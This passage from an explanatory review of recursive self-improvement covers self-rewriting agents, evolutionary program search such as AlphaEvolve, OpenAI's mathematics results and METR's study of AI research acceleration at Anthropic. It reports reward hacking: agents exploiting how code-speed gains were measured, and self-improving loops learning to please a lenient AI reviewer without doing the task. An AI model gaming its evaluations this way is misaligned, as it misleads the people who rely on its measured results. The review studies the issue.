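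The size of the gain is misleading, though. The original task agent scored 0 because it did not give its grades in the required format, regardless of how well the underlying model could grade. Part of the 0.62 came from fixing the format. The transferred meta agents could reliably do this within 50 attempts and the original one usually could not, but this is an easy test. It does not show how much better the transferred meta agents would be at finding improvements after the obvious faults were gone.

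In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep rewriting both parts for 200 rounds. Those that started with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. A compounding advantage should have grown over that time, unless the task left too little room for it to grow. For comparison, a human-built grader scored 0.670. The result fits a head start better than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. The researchers say their experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

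### Putting the improved agent in charge

A more direct test is to let an improved agent run the loop and see whether it does better than the agent that ran it before. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI did this with their system AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed dollar budget to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent's solutions score higher on data withheld from that agent.

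Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 earned by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting, though the version from step 47 beat it on two of them.

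The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements did not arrive faster as the run went on. The research agents got better, but the human-built agent proposed every rewrite, so there was little reason to expect improvements to speed up.

The researchers' "ignition test" put the agent from step 47 in charge of improving a research agent. They compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps with the same research agent to improve. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be important if it held up. But with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, and they say a decisive one would cost too much. The test found no sign of a large advantage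 for the evolved agent, though it could easily have missed a modest one.

On separate tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, the loop also made the agent less likely to exploit the way gains were measured, though the system had not selected for this. The researchers checked whether measured gains survived when the code became part of a real training program. The starting agent had exploited the measurement in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

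### Evaluators that evolve too

An agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The name "Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

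The search runs in stages:

1. It freezes one evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, which scores the agents' work for the whole stage.
2. Meanwhile, the improver rewrites both agents and evaluators. The system scores the new evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor.
3. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator takes over if it has done better on the anchor than the current one.
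4. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes two standards.

The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The search could use the benchmark's own tests as well as the evolving reviewer. The baseline combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with an editable improver but had no evolving reviewer. Both searches ran their coding agents on GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the setting at which it does the least reasoning. The researchers then tried the best agents at higher settings too:

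| Coding agent | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a simple standard scaffold | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best agent from the baseline | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Best agent from the Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The main comparison is 82.1% against 75.0%, or 23 solved tasks against 21, from only 28 test tasks and one run of each search. The base model scored 83.0% without any search when set to high effort, and the evolved agent's lead over it at that setting was less than one task.

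Iacob and colleagues emphasise that their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, kept improving while the baseline levelled off. By their weighted count of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, the baseline created its best agent after 429 million tokens and ran to 2,533 million. The Red Queen Gödel Machine created its best agent after 587 million and ran to 2,877 million. It improved for longer than the baseline, but it found no better agent in about the last four-fifths of its run.

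The evolving reviewer may not explain much of the difference either. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts gave the search little guidance. The last reviewer was much stricter, but it took over after the search had created the winning agent. Working on both jobs may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code that the coder and reviewer shared or both of their roles. The difference could also be due to chance, because each search was run only once.

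Evaluators that evolve matter more for tasks with no benchmark, such as writing research papers. In one experiment, a fixed AI reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the AI writer's validation papers. Self-improving loops can learn to satisfy the evaluator without doing the task. To counter this, the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, but it agreed with real conference decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run.

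At about equal search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from the baseline's writer. No human experts judged the papers, so the higher rate could reflect better research or writing better tailored to AI reviewers.

The anchor keeps evaluators from becoming more lenient over time, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits them. Even from a good set of examples, an evaluator learns only the distinctions that the labels contain. The method therefore does not close the verifier gap for ideas whose value no existing examples reveal.

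### What the systems can edit

All six systems below leave the weights of their language models fixed.

| System | What it can edit | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and workflow | The benchmark, the model that diagnoses failures, and the rules for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and workflow | The benchmark and the clade-based search rules |
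| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and workflow | The benchmark, the search rules and the three kinds of edit |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | The tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search strategy, memory and prompts | The tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting rewrites and, in the main run, the agent that proposes them |
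| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The task agents, the improver and the learned evaluators | The benchmarks and anchor examples, the search rules and the rule for replacing evaluators |

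## Evolving programs for mathematics and engineering

The agents in the previous section rewrote themselves to get better at a range of tasks. A narrower version of the same loop has had more practical success. In it, a language model rewrites a program that solves one outside problem, such as packing circles into a square or scheduling jobs in a data centre.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

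Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind. One of its tasks was to find a large "cap set", a set of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, which gives too many subsets to try them all. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. The best function produced a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

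AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on whole programs instead of short functions. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop that such systems share:

1. A database stores programs with their scores, often in separate groups so that one design does not take over.
2. The system picks one or more parents from the database and usually favours high scores.
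3. A language model reads the parents. It either edits one of them or combines ideas from several.
4. An automatic test runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

In one of AlphaEvolve's problems, the program must place 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The test checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. Only the programs change during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve does not train its language models on the problem.

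### Records in mathematics and savings at Google

AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%, according to Smith's (2026) summary in *The Little Scientist*. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48.

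Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. Novikov and colleagues reported that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which shortened the training run by 1%.

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the second result is a small case of an AI system speeding up its own development. Even if ten successive rounds each saved another 1%, training would still take about 90% as long as before. The process also depended on people, who chose which code to improve and wrote the tests.

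### Sampling without evolution

These records show that the whole process works, but not which parts of it produced the results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolution with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three that ran successfully and asks for 20 more. It repeats this for ten rounds and then starts again. It picks the three programs at random, so high-scoring programs are no more likely to be used as parents.

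AlphaEvolve is not public, so the researchers tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI with a similar design. They chose nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and gave each method $20 per problem, the same short prompts and models from the Gemini 2.5 family:

| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
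| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
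| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

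The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the closer results. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three with the short prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

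Sampling also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method, plain and sequential sampling both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in six. Plain sampling did so in only two, which suggests that building on earlier attempts matters more for complicated software.

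In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues used plain sampling and two evolutionary systems to design scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. Every selected scaffold lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points and was more accurate than the scaffolds on the new questions. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck on a small, noisy test, which is a risk for anyone who evolves agents.

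### Changing the problem instead of the search

All the methods got the same result on the uncertainty inequality, and Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the methods had reached the limit of the search space. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Suppose both are zero or negative at the centre, and each has a distance from the centre beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances is always at least some constant C. The product for any such function is an upper limit on C, so a smaller product is a better result.

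Earlier mathematicians, and then AlphaEvolve, considered only functions of this form:

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²)

Each H is a fixed polynomial, evaluated at √(2π)x. The function must equal zero at the centre, so any one α value can be calculated from the others, and the search had to find only three numbers.

Gideoni and colleagues added four more terms and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new formulation gained roughly 20 times as much. Results worsened when the researchers shrank the search space of the packing problem by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

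The researchers conclude that current systems show "a confined form of open-endedness", because experts, not the systems, choose the formulation. They also cite a later AlphaEvolve study of 67 problems, in which Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and others noted that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

This is strong evidence that a fixed formulation can cap progress. A language model could easily propose adding terms to the sum, but the test accepted only three numbers, so no program could act on the idea. A system could get past this by rewriting its own test, but it would then face a version of the verifier gap.

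A wider space can also take longer to search. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran sequential sampling on the uncertainty problem with only 200 programs per run. They probably used the wider formulation, since one run of their own system reached 0.3482. Sequential sampling averaged 0.3596 in its better configuration, worse than the 0.3521 that every method had found in the narrow space with a larger budget.

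### When building on earlier programs helps

One objection to the simple-baselines study is that a $20 budget is too small for evolution to show its advantage. Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were normal or generous for the field, and that ShinkaEvolve's developers had spent only about $12 on circle packing. They also cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

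Still, their own table partly supports the objection. On four of the nine problems, none of the $20 searches reached the record from before AlphaEvolve. The largest gap was on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve found 593 in 11 dimensions, while the cheap searches found at most 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, and therefore expect repeated improvement to help on problems like this. AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge and probably much more money, so its lead doesn't prove that evolution was responsible.

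Long chains of improvements should favour evolution. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of making each. It would make all five at once in about one of every 100,000 tries. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in total. But this works only if the test rewards every step, as in Avida, where the hardest operation evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded.

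Experiments that compare the two approaches directly have given mixed results:

- *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had 64 proposals from the same model. Evolution kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs.
- Smith tested ten versions of a loop in which an agent had to form hypotheses, make predictions and learn from the results. The task was to write software that finds recurring patterns in DNA. Seven versions failed to beat repeated draws from the same model and prompt. The full version did worse than plain sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The winner was also a loop, but it showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.
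- Chen and colleagues beat both sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve in most settings across 11 mathematical problems. Their system compares good programs with bad ones, names the ideas that seem to explain the difference, and asks for new programs with or without those ideas.

Smith concludes that such agents do not reason beyond what the model learned in training. One task is too little evidence for a claim that broad, but the experiment shows that an elaborate procedure can look scientific without improving the result. Very simple loops can also do very well. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that a single script set ten new records for $28. The script kept only the best program and called a language model once per round.

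The ranking of search strategies can also change with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the strategy that was worst with a single run was best with 40. On another, long runs wasted money that would have been better spent on a larger number of runs.

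### Why runs stall

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), ten runs with identical settings ended with very different scores. Each run kept only its best program and had the model change it. Some runs improved steadily, while others stopped improving early in a budget of 512 because every later change the model proposed either lowered the score or broke the program.

Showing a model its earlier work can itself cause a plateau. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) explains this with Bayes' rule. Let A* be the best algorithm, and let "context" mean the earlier programs and feedback in the prompt:

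P(A* given task and context) / P(A* given task) = P(context given task and A*) / P(context given task)

Suppose a model that sees only the task writes the best algorithm once in 100 attempts. If the programs in the prompt are half as likely to appear alongside that algorithm as they are in general, including them cuts the chance of writing it to one in 200. The model then writes more programs like the ones it has seen, and these fill later prompts. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, OpenEvolve (an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve) and ShinkaEvolve both did worse than the model without evolution, and they did not improve as the search continued.

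Chen and colleagues identify a related problem. If all the best circle-packing programs start from a hexagonal pattern and use the same optimiser, comparing their scores cannot show which idea matters. So when progress stops, their system prompts the model to avoid the popular ideas for a while. This resembles a search for novelty, but the system still optimises a fixed objective.

Another remedy is to train the model during the search. In *From Search to Signal*, Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) rewarded a model for writing programs that the search kept and was likely to reuse as parents. They compared six versions, including one with an untrained model, and their method had the best average result on three of four optimisation tasks. Its lead over the strongest alternative kind of reward was small enough to be due to chance. Training changes which programs the model tends to propose, which an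 archive can do only through the prompt.

### Single prompts to a stronger model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all by an unreleased general model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

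The range of problems is also wider than in program evolution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which are single objects like the ones AlphaEvolve looks for. Most of the others are general proofs. A model that writes a proof can choose its own definitions and methods, so people need to fix only the problem statement. In this respect, the model had more freedom than the programs that could adjust only three numbers.

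The outer procedure also seems to have become simpler as the models improved. In February, OpenAI's model tried the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and the company judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) includes prompts that imitate how the company's staff had guided the model by hand. By October, most results needed no such guidance.

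In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that outsiders did not know the procedure, the failure rate or whether the model had worked through repeated attempts. OpenAI has disclosed part of this. The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten results. The training methods also remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each part of training contributed to the improvement.

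A model can search even when it is given only a single prompt. During three hours of reasoning, it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, as it learned to do in training. Trying 4,000 problems and publishing the successes is also a form of selection. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of an average result at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000.

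The hardest problems still seem to need more than one agent and one prompt. OpenAI excluded a major October result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from its description of the standard procedure. Its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used ten thousand agents that exchanged intermediate results, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*.

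Both patterns fit the earlier calculation. If training raises the chance of each improvement from one in ten to nine in ten, a single attempt at a five-step problem succeeds 59% of the time, and an outer search adds little. The same model would still fail at a 50-step problem in about 199 of 200 single attempts, so a search that saves partial progress becomes useful again. Outer search may therefore remain useful as models improve, but for harder problems.

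Engineering adds another reason to keep a search loop around the model. How fast code runs depends on hardware details that a model may not know, so even a very strong model would have to propose a change, measure its effect and try again. AlphaEvolve's modest changes saved Google computing time, whereas Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

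## What AI laboratories' acceleration shows about compounding improvement

AlphaEvolve, a single tool, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI laboratories now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones, including writing code and preparing training tasks, so a whole laboratory is a far larger improvement loop than any self-rewriting agent. Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each gain in capability helps produce the next.

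### Three kinds of growth

A simple model makes the rate of improvement proportional to capability raised to a power:

dA/dt = c × A^r

Here A is capability, t is time in years, c is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If A starts at 1 and c is 0.2, growth begins at a rate of 20% a year in every case:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
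| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 20 | 9 | 54.6 | no value |

With r = 0.5, the growth rate falls to 10% a year by year 10 and to about 7% by year 20. With r = 1 it stays at 20%, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 1.5 it reaches 40% in year 5 and 200% in year 9, and capability becomes infinite in year 10.

A search can run forever in all three cases. With r = 0.5, capability eventually passes any level, although each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into ten years. In practice some limit, such as the energy supply, would lower r before then, and the search could continue more slowly. Even a negative r allows endless improvement. The power law that Lenski and colleagues fitted to data from their bacteria never stops rising, though it corresponds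 to an r of about −9.5.

The value of r also depends on the scale. If an index rises by one point each time A doubles, exponential growth in A appears as a straight line on the index, giving an r of 0.

### What sets the exponent

Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research done per year. As with the processors in Chalmers's speed explosion, growth is then exponential (r = 1) if each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before. If it needs 1.4 times as much, r is 1.5, and if it needs 2.8 times, r is 0.5.

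There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find in many fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a measurable form of the complexity brake. Chips still improved exponentially because the industry kept hiring, so steady progress can hide a steep fall in what each researcher achieves.

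The usual measure of progress in AI software is how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3 times a year for 2012 to 2023, and estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates around 6 times a year. The earlier estimate covers only the first stage of training, while MIRI's includes later stages and measures the fall in computation needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached, so the estimates don't form a clear trend. Nor are they enough to calculate r, since spending on researchers and experiments grew over the same years.

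Compute, or processing power, can hold r down because researchers need it to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Suppose doubling AI's capability quadruples the useful labour it supplies. With fixed compute, software research then goes about 2.1 times as fast. If the next doubling needs twice as much research, r is about 1.1 and growth accelerates slightly. If it needs three times as much, r is about 0.5.

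Fixed compute could limit progress more than this formula implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some algorithms' advantage over older ones grows with compute. Suppose a new algorithm is twice as efficient as an old one in small training runs and ten times as efficient in large ones. If training runs grow each year, a researcher comparing the two algorithms at each year's scale will measure steady software progress, even if nobody invents anything further. This measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

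Evaluation can also keep r low. If a research cycle takes ten days, six for writing code and four for testing the result, an AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the cycle to 4.6 days. Even instant coding would make the cycle only 2.5 times as fast. More capable models may also need longer tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

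### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has made an unusually close study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

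Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
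| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

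Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. METR saw no strong bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

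### Ten times the labour for twice the speed

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If only software sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, for example, it must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
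2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute did not speed up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity. The company also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that researchers got more than twice as much done, if the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree with that analysis.

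Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent because a laboratory can train a model with relatively little compute after using a lot on the experiments that showed how. If software did supply most of the earlier growth, say four-fifths, Cotra's first step needs a factor of only 2.25.

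The main objection to METR's 80% is also based on the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. The correction matters for compounding because smarter models don't automatically come with more chips, which someone has to build and pay for.

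There is still a case for strong feedback even if AI contributed little to the faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI did not cause the faster progress, and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up, then research effort must have been more productive than expected, which strengthens the third link. Davidson finds the evidence for the first link much stronger than before, but the evidence for the second only slightly stronger, since compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the question of whether full automation of AI research would set off an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

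### A single jump or a feedback loop

If r is above 1, capability in the simple model becomes infinite at a finite time, and the growth rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the table, growth was 20% a year at the start and 40% at year 5, and capability became infinite at year 10. So if feedback alone had doubled a laboratory's growth rate over one year, capability in the model would become infinite a year later. Cotra describes a similar naive extrapolation, in which compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

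A growth rate that doubled once and then stayed constant would fit METR's two averages equally well. Growth after the jump would be exponential, with r = 1. This may have happened before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore double the pace without any compounding. To distinguish a one-time increase from compounding, outsiders would need to know whether the rate kept climbing during the past year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one sudden jump in capability with otherwise unchanged progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models are still consistent with one lasting change of pace.

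Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much capability feeds back into research. Forecasters often measure an AI system by its task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's was growing. Because the feedback loop depends on real research, doubling a benchmark score may yield much less than twice the useful labour. Similarly, in the small-scale Hyperagents experiments, transferred improvers gave a clear head start but no lasting lead.

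### People inside the loop

Anthropic and its competitors choose what their models should be good at, train them to score well on it, buy or write new training data, and replace tests that have become too easy. Because this work is directed at chosen goals, its acceleration is fairly good evidence that AI can help people improve AI faster, but only weak evidence about what a goal-free search could do alone. The work also differs from a program rewriting itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen observes that current models have no special insight into their own workings, and that automated research may mostly consist of selecting data, adjusting settings and improving training tasks, much as human researchers do. This supports one part of the original claim, since capability is growing quickly even though neither the models nor their makers fully understand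 how the models work.

The idea of open-endedness can also be applied to a system that includes people. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, worth about $10 billion, that turns expert knowledge into training tasks. For example, a company hires a specialist in cross-border buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of these environments, and AI agents have begun to help make them, for instance by interviewing the experts. invertedpassion calls this a crude form of recursive improvement that is already under way.

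The whole process resembles POET on the scale of an economy, with new tasks appearing as the learners master old ones. It also avoids the limit that stopped POET, because people can add kinds of task, representations and tests that nobody planned at the start. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, it may well be open-ended for the people involved, because they keep being surprised by its products and learning from them. But the continued novelty comes partly from human invention, so it doesn't show that the models could keep the process going if people stopped contributing.

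Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that they could. One objection is that models have improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as coding and mathematics, because developers train them on those tasks. It doesn't follow that they are improving at the other skills that research needs. Another objection is that many copies of one model share the same training, so a closed loop will converge on similar ideas.

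Salvaggio's best evidence is a 2026 study in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not use feedback well, and they persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. A similar weakness appeared in the agents that ran the rebuilt Picbreeder, which filled its archive with near-copies.

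These objections are strong against a loop that runs without people, but weaker against METR's finding, which is about a laboratory staffed by people. An AI that codes and runs experiments well but chooses research directions badly could still double the pace of progress if researchers chose the directions. How fast people can make good choices would then limit the pace, and r would fall as everything else got quicker. Human judgement is also a less fixed barrier than Salvaggio implies, because the laboratories can record researchers' decisions and train models on them.

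Better public data could help to settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their compute. If progress kept accelerating while people chose fewer of the goals, tasks and tests, Salvaggio's argument would be much weaker. If progress slowed instead, human judgement would be the likely bottleneck, provided that compute had kept growing as before.
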